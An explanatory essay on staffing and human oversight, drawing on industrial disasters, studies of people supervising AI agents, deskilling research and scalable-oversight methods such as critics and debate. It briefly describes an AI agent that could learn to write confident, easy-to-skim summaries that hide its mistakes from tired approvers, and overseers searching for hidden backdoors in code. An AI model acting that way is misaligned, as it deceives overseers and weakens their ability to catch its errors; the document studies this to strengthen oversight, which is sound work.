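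A royal commission questioned many of the people involved. *Assessing Longford Gas Plant 1 Staffing Arrangements* (Conlin and O'Meara, 2004) uses that evidence to reconstruct the working conditions of the panel operator, who ran the plant from the control room. Between about 8:00 and 10:30 that morning, an operator was helping to test alarms at a pumping station 80 kilometres away. From about 9:00 to 11:30, the same operator was also involved in shutting down equipment unrelated to the trouble. When the panel operator radioed for help with a heater, the operator outside said he would be back in ten minutes, which was too long.

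Alarms had also lost much of their meaning. Staff on one shift counted 8,500 in a day, an average of about one every ten seconds. During the night before the accident, the liquid in one vessel rose past its alarm level and then beyond the instrument's range, but the panel operator did not attend to it. The plant had often suffered from blockages of *hydrates*, icy solids that form in gas pipes, and staff seem to have assumed that other problems had the same cause.

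An engineer on site might have recognised that the cold metal was dangerous, and a second panel operator might have dealt with the rising liquid hours earlier. But staffing was only part of the failure. The commission concluded that the ultimate cause was Esso's failure to give employees the knowledge they needed, and extra operators with the same training might also have missed the danger. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Commission blames Esso for Longford disaster*, Esso had never carried out a hazard study of the plant that its own rules required, and the commission believed the study would have revealed the danger of losing the warm oil. The plant also lacked valves that staff could close remotely, so the damage spread further than it might have.

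### Texas City: a screen that showed 7.9 feet

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's Texas City refinery were restarting a unit and filling a tall tower with liquid. At 1:04 p.m. the liquid was 158 feet deep, but the control system indicated 7.9 feet, according to the *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) from the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents. Sixteen minutes later, liquid that had escaped from the overfilled tower exploded, killing 15 people and injuring another 180.

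The operator could have discovered the mistake by comparing the liquid going into the unit with the liquid coming out. However, his screen showed only what was leaving. Operators had also worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row. A CSB investigator said that such fatigue could lead people to fixate on one figure, such as a level that appeared to be falling, and ignore others, as quoted by Paradies (2007), in *Was Fatigue a Root Cause of BP Texas City Explosion?*

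An earlier staffing assessment had recommended an extra control-room operator for the start-up, but the refinery had not assigned one. A rested colleague might have asked where all the liquid was going. But the CSB also examined whether distraction, including from understaffing, contributed to the accident, and concluded that it had not. The operator had time to check the level, but the instrument gave a false reading that would also have misled a colleague who trusted it.

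Other decisions turned the overflow into a disaster. The refinery sent the excess to an old stack with no flare to burn it off, and had put trailers nearby. All 15 deaths occurred in or near trailers, some of which stood as close as 121 feet to the equipment that released the liquid, according to the CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Concludes Organizational and Safety Deficiencies at All Levels*. Moving those trailers could have saved many lives even if nobody had noticed the tower filling. The CSB blamed failings at every level of BP and wanted regulators to require companies to assess how downsizing and budget cuts affect safety.

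### Can the team detect, diagnose and recover in time?

Accident reports rarely name staffing as a cause. Brabazon and Conlin suspected this was partly because a link is hard to prove and partly because investigators take the number of staff for granted, though it could also mean that staffing seldom matters. Their report for HSE offers a way to test a team before an accident.

The assessors choose specific emergencies, including the worst ones and the ones that would keep staff busiest. For each, they record where everyone is at the start and how much time remains before the plant can no longer return to a safe state. They then work through eight sets of yes-or-no questions, three about detecting the problem and five about diagnosing it and recovering.

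An assessor might begin by asking whether somebody is always in the control room. If not, how long can the operator be away, and could an emergency become unrecoverable in that time? What happens if he falls while away? If a pager would alert him, how reliable is it? The team fails the assessment if it has no good answer to any one of the essential questions.

A team that passes goes on to the *ladders*, which are scales from poor to best practice. They cover areas such as fatigue, training, and whether operators would hesitate to shut down a plant because of the cost. The training ladder starts with informal instruction from colleagues. To reach an acceptable rung, a site must give operators regular refresher training and assessment on major emergencies.

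The method does not calculate the right number of staff. A team that fails may need another person, but it may also be able to pass with a better alarm or a different division of tasks. Brabazon and Conlin cite simulator research on nuclear power plants that supports this. Larger crews did better with conventional controls, because the extra person could gather information, but an extra person added little when advanced displays had already combined that information. However, the advanced controls increased workload, especially for small crews.

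The evidence for the method is modest. Brabazon and Conlin tried it with HSE inspectors and at a few plants to learn whether people could use it, but they did not carry out a full assessment or test whether plants that pass have fewer accidents. They considered the results hard to manipulate, but someone at an industry seminar called the system very subjective and dependent on the auditor. HSE's *Human factors* still lists it as essential guidance for checking staffing before and after a change, and the Energy Institute's *Safe Staffing Arrangements* (2004) extends it to automated plant.

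Conlin and O'Meara found that Longford fell short on all six of the method's basic principles, such as limiting distractions and having help available in time. Their analysis shows that the method can organise the evidence from a disaster. It is weaker evidence that the method would have predicted one, because they already knew the outcome and Conlin had helped write the method.

### A stormy evening at a ferry company

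The same questions apply to an AI service desk. In this invented case, a ferry company uses an AI agent to answer customers, change their bookings and issue refunds. In the evening, one supervisor watches the agent and takes the calls it passes on. Only an on-call engineer can stop the agent, and the duty manager has to agree. When the agent cancels a booking, the company holds the place for 40 minutes before putting it back on sale.

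At 18:00 on a stormy Friday, the port cancels one sailing. A faulty timetable file also lists all of Saturday's sailings as cancelled, and the agent starts cancelling three valid bookings a minute. Every customer gets a prompt, polite answer, so the containment rate looks excellent.

The supervisor is on the phone with stranded passengers. At 18:14 a caller asks why her Saturday ferry is off when the port's website says it is running. The supervisor blames the storm, much as the Longford staff blamed hydrates. A similar call at 18:20 makes her suspicious. Between other calls, she takes 12 minutes to read the agent's conversations and find the bad file. She then takes 6 minutes to reach the duty manager, and the engineer needs another 15 to log in, stop the agent and freeze the cancelled places.

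It is now 18:53. The first place went back on sale at 18:40, so the team is 13 minutes too late, and 39 customers may have lost their places.

| Arrangement | Detected | Diagnosed | Agent stopped | Compared with 18:40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original team | 18:20 | 18:32 | 18:53 | 13 minutes late |
| A colleague takes the phones | 18:14 | 18:20 | 18:41 | 1 minute late |
| The supervisor can stop the agent herself | 18:20 | 18:32 | 18:33 | 7 minutes early |
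| An alarm sounds after an unusual number of cancellations | 18:03 | 18:15 | 18:36 | 4 minutes early |
| The alarm, and a supervisor who can stop the agent | 18:03 | 18:15 | 18:16 | 24 minutes early |

A second person helps a great deal but doesn't save the first few bookings. Giving the supervisor a stop button does save them, and it costs much less. An assessor would also ask what happens if she takes a ten-minute break at 18:20. The team would then miss the deadline by three minutes with only the button, but would still have time to spare if it also had the alarm.

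The supervisor must also be willing to press the button. If her manager judges her by how many customers wait for an answer, she may hesitate to stop the agent on the busiest evening of the month. A recorded message with the port's phone number would be a safe state, though not a good service, so she doesn't have to find staff to replace the agent. Replacing it might take 18 people if it handles 180 contacts an hour and a person handles ten.

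### People supervising AI agents

The ferry supervisor was lucky that two customers phoned to say something was wrong. *Looks Fine to Me*, the October 2026 experiment with 36 programmers mentioned earlier, tested what people do without such a warning.

Each participant used an AI agent to write six short programs. Two of the agent's programs were correct, two were wrong and failed an automated check, and two had a *silent defect*, meaning they were wrong but passed. The instructions said that the check covered only basic functions. Even so, participants fixed only 28 (39 percent) of the 71 silent defects for which there were results.

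| What participants did | Silent defects, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked anything beyond the automated check | 65 |
| Checked a risk related to the program's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that would reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes. The largest drop-off was between checking anything at all and checking something relevant, so telling people what could go wrong would have helped more than telling them to check more. In one task, the agent's billing program ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

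When participants missed a silent defect, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79 percent of cases. Time was more informative. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. They also spent more of the time not typing on the tasks where they dealt with it, so a manager who measures activity could easily mistake the most careful reviewers for idle ones.

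Knowledge of the subject seemed to matter more than experience with AI agents, which made no clear difference. Beginner Python programmers fixed 17 percent of the silent defects and advanced ones fixed 57 percent, but these two groups had only six and seven people.

People may check more carefully after a visible failure, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a program had failed its check, but only one of 11 when one correct program came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, but the drop would fit the older finding that people watch a system less when it seems reliable.

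The 39 percent is not an error rate for real workplaces, because the tasks were short, the researchers had planted the defects, and success ranged from 8 to 75 percent across tasks. How people failed is more useful to know, and a second study suggests that professionals take the same shortcut. Some of the 17 experienced developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* treated test results as guarantees that code was correct. This saves a lot of time and is sensible when the tests are good, but silent defects get past it.

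Checking everything is an unattractive alternative. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave people with relevant expertise 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 student answers, about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the system's typical mistakes or concentrating on borderline marks. The workshops were small and studied people's experience, so they don't show which approach catches the most errors.

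### Approval fatigue

Many agents ask permission before they act. If an agent asks 100 times a day and 99 requests are harmless, the user soon learns to click yes. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) calls this *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Their position paper makes the larger claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that as agents do more, people lose both the skill to judge the work and their awareness of what is happening. They also describe a danger that Bainbridge did not consider. Developers may use people's approvals to train the next version of an agent. If tired people approve confident, easy-to-skim summaries, the agent may learn to write more of them, which would make its mistakes easier to miss.

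Mitchell and colleagues offer this loop as a possibility and have not measured it. Their broader claim also relies partly on studies of people who use AI to write or think, rather than supervise it. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* got better at supervising over one session, fixing 28 percent of silent defects in the first round and 51 percent in the second, after they had seen their results. One session can't reveal a decline over several years, but it shows that people need not get worse at supervising an agent when they learn what they missed.

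Their proposed remedies change how reviewers, agents and employers work. A reviewer can write down her own view before seeing the agent's answer. An agent can finish a sensible unit of work and present it all at once, interrupting her five times a day instead of 100. Employers can schedule breaks, move people between tasks, and stop rewarding them for approving quickly. They can also plant known errors, as in the silent trials described earlier.

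Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the computer. Planting errors is compatible with this warning if the employer tells reviewers that it does so, removes each planted error before it can do harm, and afterwards identifies which errors it planted. Reviewers can then keep an accurate idea of how often the agent itself is wrong.

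Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns something to read, while an agent takes actions that a person must authorise, and that agents are improving too fast for people to catch up. The first reply is persuasive, but the second could support the opposite conclusion, because an agent that improves quickly may also make fewer of the mistakes people are there to catch. To judge which conclusion is right, an employer needs to know how many errors still go undetected.

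### Where the comparison with a plant breaks down

Like a plant operator, the supervisor of an AI agent has trouble with rare events and needs time, information and the authority to stop the process. In other ways, her position is worse. The level in a tank follows physical laws, so if one instrument fails, someone can still work out the level from what flows in and out. No instrument measures whether an answer to a customer is wrong. The supervisor may also oversee dozens of agents doing different work, while a plant operator watches one process he has known for years. And an agent can give a fluent justification for a wrong answer, which a faulty gauge can't do for a wrong reading.

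A programmer supervising an AI agent also has more time than most plant operators, because much of the agent's work can wait. She can leave its code unused until tomorrow, while a pilot has to respond to a stall immediately. The extra time helps because, as Bainbridge noted at the end of her paper, people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure.

An employer can often create this extra time. If the ferry company held cancelled places for two hours instead of 40 minutes, the original team would pass the test with 67 minutes to spare, without adding another person, an alarm or a stop button. However, the company would leave some places empty for longer on evenings when other passengers want them.

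## How checking skill is lost, measured and kept

More time helps the ferry supervisor only if she can still tell a wrong cancellation from a right one. An organisation's *verification capacity* is its people's ability to detect a specified kind of error without their usual automated checker. It can be low for three reasons, which need different remedies.

Suppose three clerks each approve an invoice with fraudulent bank details after their firm's fraud software has missed the fraud. Anna used to catch such frauds, but the software has done this work for four years and she has forgotten the signs. Ben joined after the software arrived and never learned them. Carla knows the signs well, but she saw the software's green tick and did not check the invoice herself.

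The firm can tell these cases apart by testing the clerks with the software switched off. Anna does badly, but old records show that she was once good at this, so she needs practice. Ben also does badly and has never done better, so he needs teaching. Carla does well, which means her trouble starts only when the tick is there, so she needs to form her own view before she sees it.

*Deskilling* is the loss of a skill, or the failure to acquire it, because automation does the work that would exercise it. Anna and Ben are both examples. Carla's problem is automation complacency, and more training in fraud might not help her.

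### Two weeks without starting the plant

Newly learned skills can fade very quickly. In *Retention of a standard operating procedure under the influence of social stress*, Kluge, Silbert and colleagues (2019) taught 76 engineering students to start up a simulated waste-water plant by completing 13 steps in a fixed order within three minutes. By the end of a two-hour session, the students were producing about 355 litres of purified gas per attempt.

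Two weeks later the students tried again without the manual. Those who had not used the simulator in the meantime produced about 138 litres on their first attempt, while those who had practised for half an hour produced about 267. By the third attempt there was no clear difference between the groups, so a refresher matters most when the first attempt has to work.

Before the final session, half the students also gave a speech and did mental arithmetic in front of an unfriendly panel. The stress had no clear effect on how much gas they produced, but it made them more likely to forget their second task, reporting the level in one tank every 50 seconds. Workers who check something while doing another job could also forget the check in an emergency.

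*Is there one best way to support skill retention?* (Frank and Kluge, 2018) describes three experiments, with 240 students in total, that compared three kinds of refresher. One group practised the start-up four times with the manual. Another was tested on it once without the manual. A third did computer exercises, such as putting the steps in order, without running the plant. The table gives the average output in litres on the first attempt two weeks after training.

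| Task | No refresher | Exercises | One test | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps in a fixed order | 83 | 113 | 135 | 207 |
| Later steps depend on a temperature | 19 | 1 | 160 | 106 |
| Two procedures at once | 44 | 157 | 159 | 294 |

At the end of training, the groups that later got no refresher produced 337, 396 and 490 litres. Their output therefore fell by at least three quarters in two weeks. Practice led to the fewest mistakes in all three experiments, though it also gave people more attempts than the test did. The exercises did not help with the task that required people to read the situation and choose what to do next.

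An operator with ten years' experience would not forget how to do a start-up in two weeks. These results apply better to someone who takes a half-day course on stepping in for an AI system and then doesn't need the training for months.

### Pilots who can steer but lose their place

Experts retain some skills much better than others. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. They averaged almost 18,000 flying hours each, but only two said they at least sometimes turned off all the automatic aids to maintain their skills.

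The pilots still steered well when flying by hand from basic instruments. As they neared the airport, they left their assigned course only once in 48 chances. They missed an assigned speed seven times in 48, compared with four times with the autopilot on, but that difference is too small to mean much.

The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that automation usually does for them, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding which step came next, and recognising faulty instruments after the researchers had secretly turned off the warnings. All 16 had learned to navigate by radio beacons, but none still practised it. When they had to use the beacons, they strayed from an assigned altitude on five of 32 occasions, by an average of 4,686 feet. Errors that large seem more likely to come from forgetting a step than from imprecise flying.

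Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots every two minutes or so what they were thinking about. The pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20 percent of the time with the autopilot flying, compared with 7 percent when they flew by hand without aids. How often a pilot's mind wandered under automation was associated with performance on the thinking tasks, so following the automation closely may preserve some skill. But the pilots took the test only once, so it can't show how much any of them had declined.

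Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, in *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, found that pilots who got little practice were worse at flying by hand. They compared 27 long-haul captains, who had averaged 3.4 landings in the past month, with 30 short-haul first officers, who had averaged 16.6. Both groups had to land without the autopilot. Seven captains strayed beyond the limits for a pilot's licence, compared with two first officers, although the captains had more than four times as many flying hours. The captains were also 20 years older on average and flew a much heavier aircraft, so practice may not explain the whole difference.

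A larger test had a similar result. *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hörmann, 2016) had 126 randomly chosen pilots fly an approach by hand, and recent practice predicted their precision better than total experience did. This is compatible with the result from Casner and colleagues, who counted only large deviations, because pilots can lose some precision and still fly acceptably.

Asking people whether they have kept their skills is a poor substitute for testing them. *Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010) reported that 30 airline pilots flew basic manoeuvres below the standard for their licence. According to Haslbeck and colleagues, the pilots had rated their own flying as better than it was.

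Offices have been studied less in this way. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied an accounting firm that withdrew a piece of software and found that its staff had lost skills. The firm's work is closer to the clerks' than a pilot's is, but other firms can't predict from a single case how much skill they will lose or how fast.

### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

The best-known medical evidence concerns doctors who search the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool to mark suspicious spots on the screen, and looked only at examinations done without the tool. The 19 experienced doctors found an adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations in the three months before the tool arrived, and in 22.4 percent of 648 examinations in the three months afterwards.

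*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for this fall, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The review found no other direct study of the question. But patients were not randomly assigned to the two periods. If staff began to save the AI for patients who seemed likely to have adenomas, for example, the rate among the others would fall even if the doctors had not lost any skill.

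Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have become used to waiting for the tool to mark something. One laboratory study found that doctors' eyes move around the screen less when the tool is on.

A Norwegian trial then found no lasting decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of the AI. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

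| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors did about as well after the AI as before it. Three of the experienced doctors got worse and three got better.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may be temporary, since the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they worked without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The experienced Norwegians also may never have relied on the tool, since it did not help them find more polyps. The trial could also have missed a modest decline. For experienced doctors, its results are compatible with anything from 24 percent lower to 12 percent higher odds of finding a polyp. The Polish study estimated 31 percent lower odds, but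 it measured adenomas, which are one type of polyp.

Even a temporary decline in skill matters to a hospital planning for an outage. The AI will fail when doctors have been using it all week, as doctors in Poland had been, and regaining their skill a month later won't help the first patients affected.

### Juniors who never learned

We can't infer much about Ben from these studies, because everyone in them had first learned to work without the tool. The students who forgot the start-up regained the skill within three attempts, but Ben never learned to do his work without the tool.

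Ordinary company data would not reveal Ben's problem either. A firm that counts invoices per clerk will find that Ben, with the software's help, is as productive as Anna ever was. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that records of AI use mostly show people applying skills they already have. Controlled studies can measure learning, but only on a small scale.

Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran an experiment on people learning a programming library, a collection of ready-made code. In *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, Gan and Gan (2026) cite this experiment as evidence that AI assistance can affect learning, and that the effect depends on how people use it. A beginner who asks why a piece of code works may well learn more than one who pastes it in. Mitchell and colleagues worry that people who use AI agents for unfamiliar work may never gain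 the basic knowledge needed to take over from the agents.

The Norwegian trial leaves this question open. Its less experienced doctors were not clearly better at finding polyps after about 17 months than at the start. They may have already learned most of what they could from practice, or the AI may have slowed their learning. A comparison group that trained without AI would have helped to settle the question.

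### How to measure verification capacity

Gan and Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University and a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, propose a way to test an organisation's people before it needs them. At the invented firm, the test would work like this.

1. Name the error, such as an invoice with fraudulent bank details, and say how soon somebody must catch it.
2. Collect 200 invoices that nobody taking the test has seen. Confirm independently that all of them are sound, then plant the error in 100.
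3. Have the clerks check some of the invoices without the software and others with it. Count the bad invoices they catch and the good ones they wrongly reject.
4. Run the software alone on the same invoices.

The good invoices are necessary because a clerk who rejected everything would catch every fraud. Gan and Gan therefore score people with the *sensitivity index*, written d′ and pronounced "d prime":

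d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of bad invoices a clerk catches, and the false-alarm rate is the share of good ones she rejects. The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0, 90 percent 1.28, 95 percent 1.645 and 5 percent −1.645. A clerk who rejects invoices at random scores 0.

A clerk who catches 90 percent of the frauds but rejects half the good invoices scores 1.28. Another who catches 64 percent of the frauds but rejects only 5 percent of the good invoices scores 2.00. The second clerk is better at telling good invoices from bad, and could catch more frauds than the first if she rejected invoices as readily.

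If the clerks and the software have independent evidence, their squared d′ values should add up to the squared d′ of the two together. The next table uses one of Gan and Gan's simulated organisations, with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent throughout.

| Who checks | Errors caught | d′ | d′ squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without the special training | 12.6% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Trained staff alone | 50.0% | 1.645 | 2.71 |
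| Software alone | 80.4% | 2.50 | 6.25 |
| Trained staff with the software | 91.1% | 2.99 | 8.96 |

The staff's special skill is 2.71 − 0.25, or 2.46. To catch 90 percent of errors without the software, while keeping false alarms at 5 percent, they would need a d′ of 1.28 + 1.645, or about 2.93. Squaring that and subtracting the 0.25 that untrained people have gives 8.31, about 3.4 times the staff's current special skill.

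The same test can find people like Carla. If staff using the software caught only 80 percent of the errors, the same as the software alone, they would be adding nothing, even though they can catch half the errors by themselves. They may be deferring to the software, or relying on the same evidence it uses. The software might also report only a pass or fail, which would hide how uncertain each result was.

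Repeating the test on the software alone with new invoices can reveal a failure even when the software appears to be running normally. If its score drops, the work has probably changed in a way the software cannot handle.

If a small office tests its clerks on 100 bad and 100 good invoices, the uncertainty in d′ squared is about 0.8 either way. That is precise enough to distinguish a team at 2.71 from one at the required 8.56, but not to detect a small loss of skill between tests. The test also measures only how well clerks catch the kinds of error somebody thought to plant. If the software is most likely to fail when the invoices become unusual, the clerks need to practise on unusual invoices.

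### Why a better checker can leave a weaker reserve

Gan and Gan also simulated three organisations that differ only in how good their automated checker is. Each decides how much practice to pay for by weighing the cost against the harm from missed errors.

Suppose an organisation has 2.46 units of skill and could pay for one more. The extra unit would raise detection from 72 to 79 percent with the weakest of the three checkers running, but only from 99.6 to 99.7 percent with the strongest. With no checker running, it would raise detection from 50 to 61 percent, but checkers in the simulation are down only 20 percent of the time. An organisation with an excellent checker therefore has little reason to pay for the extra skill, even if it bears all the losses from missed errors.

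| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Caught while it works | Caught when it first fails | Caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strongest | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These results come from a simulation in which Gan and Gan chose the costs, the speed of forgetting and the frequency of failures for illustration. Their proof that a better checker reduces investment in skill also depends on assumptions, including that the checker makes extra skill less useful while it is working. Some tools make skill more useful. For example, a scanner that produces detailed images may be more useful to an expert who can interpret them.

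Averaged over working and failed periods, the organisation with the strongest checker misses 8.8 percent of errors, compared with 15.0 percent for the one with the weakest, so the table doesn't show that buying the strongest checker is a mistake. But a manager may see the 99.3 percent and wrongly assume that the people behind it could cope if the checker failed.

### Enough skill to last until help arrives

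Many contingency plans promise to retrain staff if the software fails, but training takes time. In another of Gan and Gan's examples, an organisation needs a skill level of 1 and loses 10 percent of its skill each period. If it starts training when the checker fails, the training has no effect until four periods later.

If skill starts at 1, it falls to 0.90, 0.81 and then 0.729 before the training helps. To still be at 1 by then, it must start at 1 ÷ 0.729, or about 1.372. If training already under way adds 0.1 each period, this replaces the loss and a starting level of 1 is enough.

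Together, the two calculations imply that a team that needs 8.31 units to catch 90 percent of errors would have to start with about 11.4, enough to catch 96 percent on the first day, to still be catching 90 percent at the last decision before new training takes effect. If it started with only 8.31, it would be catching about 81 percent by then.

The 10 percent is invented, so an organisation has to measure its own rate by retesting people after a known interval. Real rates can be close to that. *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training* found that beginners kept about 76 percent of their gain in speed, 68 percent of their reduction in errors and 60 percent of their gain in quality. If the loss was steady, they lost 7 to 12 percent of these gains each quarter. The estimates are rough, and beginners may forget faster than experts. Staff turnover belongs in the same calculation,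 because a team also loses skill when its best checker leaves.

### Practice rules and other remedies

Nuclear power and aviation already require recent practice. Under the American rules that Gan and Gan describe, a reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to stay active, roughly a tenth of a full-time job. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. Operators also take a test every year and practise specified emergencies, on a simulator where necessary.

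An airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft in the past 90 days. That may be too few to keep a pilot's flying precise. The long-haul captains in Haslbeck's test were landing about ten times per 90 days, and a quarter of them still exceeded a licensing limit. A quota is easy to enforce, but the right number depends on how well people perform when tested.

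It also matters whether anyone counts the right kind of practice. In 2013 the US aviation regulator encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later, government auditors found the regulator had no good way to know how often they did. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports that some pilots avoid flying by hand because they fear the airline's data monitoring will flag their deviations. Clerks would likewise avoid working without their software if a manager marked them down for being slow when they did. The EU's AI Act requires competent overseers for high-risk systems but, as Gan and Gan note, does not specify how they are to stay competent when AI does the routine work.

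*Simulators* let people practise emergencies that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for. Vogel, Conein and colleagues (2025) tested short refresher sessions in the chemical industry and found that virtual-reality practice led to fewer errors and faster responses in emergency exercises. But people can get good at simulated emergencies without experiencing the variety of ordinary work. In the survey Halldale reported, most pilots thought simulator training alone was not enough.

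*Rotation* gives people that variety. Haslbeck and Hörmann suggest moving pilots more often between long-haul and short-haul flights. An office could have each clerk check invoices without the software for one week in eight. Checking would be somewhat slower that week, but the firm could still run the software afterwards to catch what the clerk missed and tell her about it. This would help Ben as well as Anna, as long as someone explains his mistakes to him.

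*Accepting more false alarms* takes effect at once. In Gan and Gan's simulation, the organisation with the strongest checker raises its detection at the moment of failure from 21.5 to 50.6 percent by letting false alarms rise from 5 to 20 percent. The skill needed for 90 percent detection falls from 8.31 to 4.26. It also creates extra work. If the invented firm had 1,000 invoices and 20 were bad, its clerks would wrongly hold 196 good ones instead of 49, and somebody would have to clear them.

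*Suspending the service* is the extreme version, in which the firm holds everything until the checker is back. It takes very little skill, as long as someone knows the checker has failed and has the authority to stop the service.

| Remedy | Whom it helps | When it takes effect | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice quota | People whose skill is fading | Before the failure | Slower routine work |
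| Simulator | People who need practice with rare emergencies | Before the failure | Building realistic cases |
| Rotation with feedback | Juniors as well as experts | Before the failure | Slower work and a colleague's time |
| More false alarms | A team with some skill left | At once | Good cases held up |
| Suspension | A team with little or no skill | At once | No service |

None of these deals directly with Carla. Gan and Gan cite a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found that even experts follow an imperfect tool's wrong advice and miss problems it doesn't flag. Training and instructions had not prevented this. Having Carla record her own judgement before she sees the tool's advice, as reviewers of AI agents can, seems more likely to help than another training course.

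### When a firm can do without a human reserve

Keeping people in practice costs money, and sometimes it is reasonable not to do it. If the invented firm can pay its suppliers a week late without much harm, and the software company always repairs faults within two days, the clerks don't need to be able to process invoices without the software. The firm can stop paying invoices until the software is repaired.

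A second automated checker can also be enough, if it catches the required share of errors on its own and does not fail for the same reasons as the first. Two programs that look up bank details in the same corrupted supplier list are no better than one. Outside help can also replace a reserve, but the firm should find out who else is relying on it. If hundreds of firms use the same software and the same few consultants, those consultants will be busy when the software fails.

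A human reserve is harder to do without when the work can't wait and a mistake can't be undone, as when a hospital has to read an emergency scan at night. It may also be cheaper than managers expect. In the simulation, requiring staff to always be able to catch at least half the errors without the checker adds about 15 percent to the costs of the organisation with the strongest checker, and nothing to the costs of the other two, which already have enough skill.

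A firm that decides to keep no reserve still has to notice when its checking software is failing, so that it can stop using it. Software that misses a new kind of fraud will keep passing the fraudulent cases. The firm therefore needs to keep testing the software with planted errors, and needs someone who understands the work well enough to keep inventing new ones.

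## What this means for scalable oversight of AI

An employer that uses software to check work can keep someone who understands the work well enough to test the software, but developers who need scalable oversight may have nobody who understands the work that well.

Suppose an AI system has written a 40,000-line program that calculates drug doses for a hospital, and a manager must decide whether to accept it. She can follow code when somebody explains it, but she couldn't have written this program and doesn't have time to read it all.

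### Four ways to help the judge

She could use an *AI critic*, a second system that reads the program and lists the flaws it finds, and then decide whether each flaw is real. McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI tested such a critic in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). On code with naturally occurring mistakes, people preferred the AI's criticism to a human reviewer's 63 percent of the time, although the AI also invented flaws. The second model in the 2026 chest-scan experiment was a critic of this kind, and it found all 24 emergencies that the first model had left out.

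In a *debate*, one AI system argues that the program is safe and another argues that it isn't. Each attacks the other's weakest claim until they disagree only about something the manager can check herself, such as whether one line uses milligrams or micrograms. She then decides who won. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in 2018, hoping that a false claim would be harder to defend than to expose.

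*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) tested whether debate helps people judge answers to questions about a story they have not read. Two AI debaters who had the text argued for different answers and quoted from it. The judges were right 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without a debate. The debaters' advantage over the judges was mainly that they had more information. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) studied a gap in ability by setting weaker AI overseers against stronger AI systems. At a gap of 400 Elo points, where the weaker of two chess players would expect about 9 percent of the points, the overseers succeeded in 52 percent of debates but only 10 percent of games about finding a hidden backdoor in code.

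The manager could also *break the task into checkable parts*. One colleague checks that the program reads each patient's weight correctly, another checks that it multiplies the weight by the right dose, and so on. If every part is right and the parts fit together, the program is right.

The manager can't tell from any of this whether her final decision is correct. To find out how well such methods work, researchers use *sandwiching*, in which the AI is more capable than the people supervising it but less capable than experts. They choose questions that experts can answer and the supervisors can't. The supervisors answer with help from the AI but not from experts, and the researchers grade their answers against the experts'. If the supervisors do as well as the experts, the method has worked, at least on those questions.

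In an early experiment, reported in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman and colleagues found that people who could chat with an unreliable AI system did substantially better on hard exam questions, and on questions about long texts, than the system did alone or than they did without it. But *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that simply combining people with AI often produces worse results than the better of the two would alone. Most of the experiments in the largest review it cites used older and simpler systems, so results with current systems may differ.

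| Method | What the person is assumed to know |
|---|---|
| AI critic | A real flaw when somebody points to it |
| Debate | The answer to the last, narrow point in dispute, even if the wrong side argues better |
| Checkable parts | What each part should do, and that correct parts will make a correct whole |
| Sandwiching | Enough to question the AI, while the experts know the right answers |

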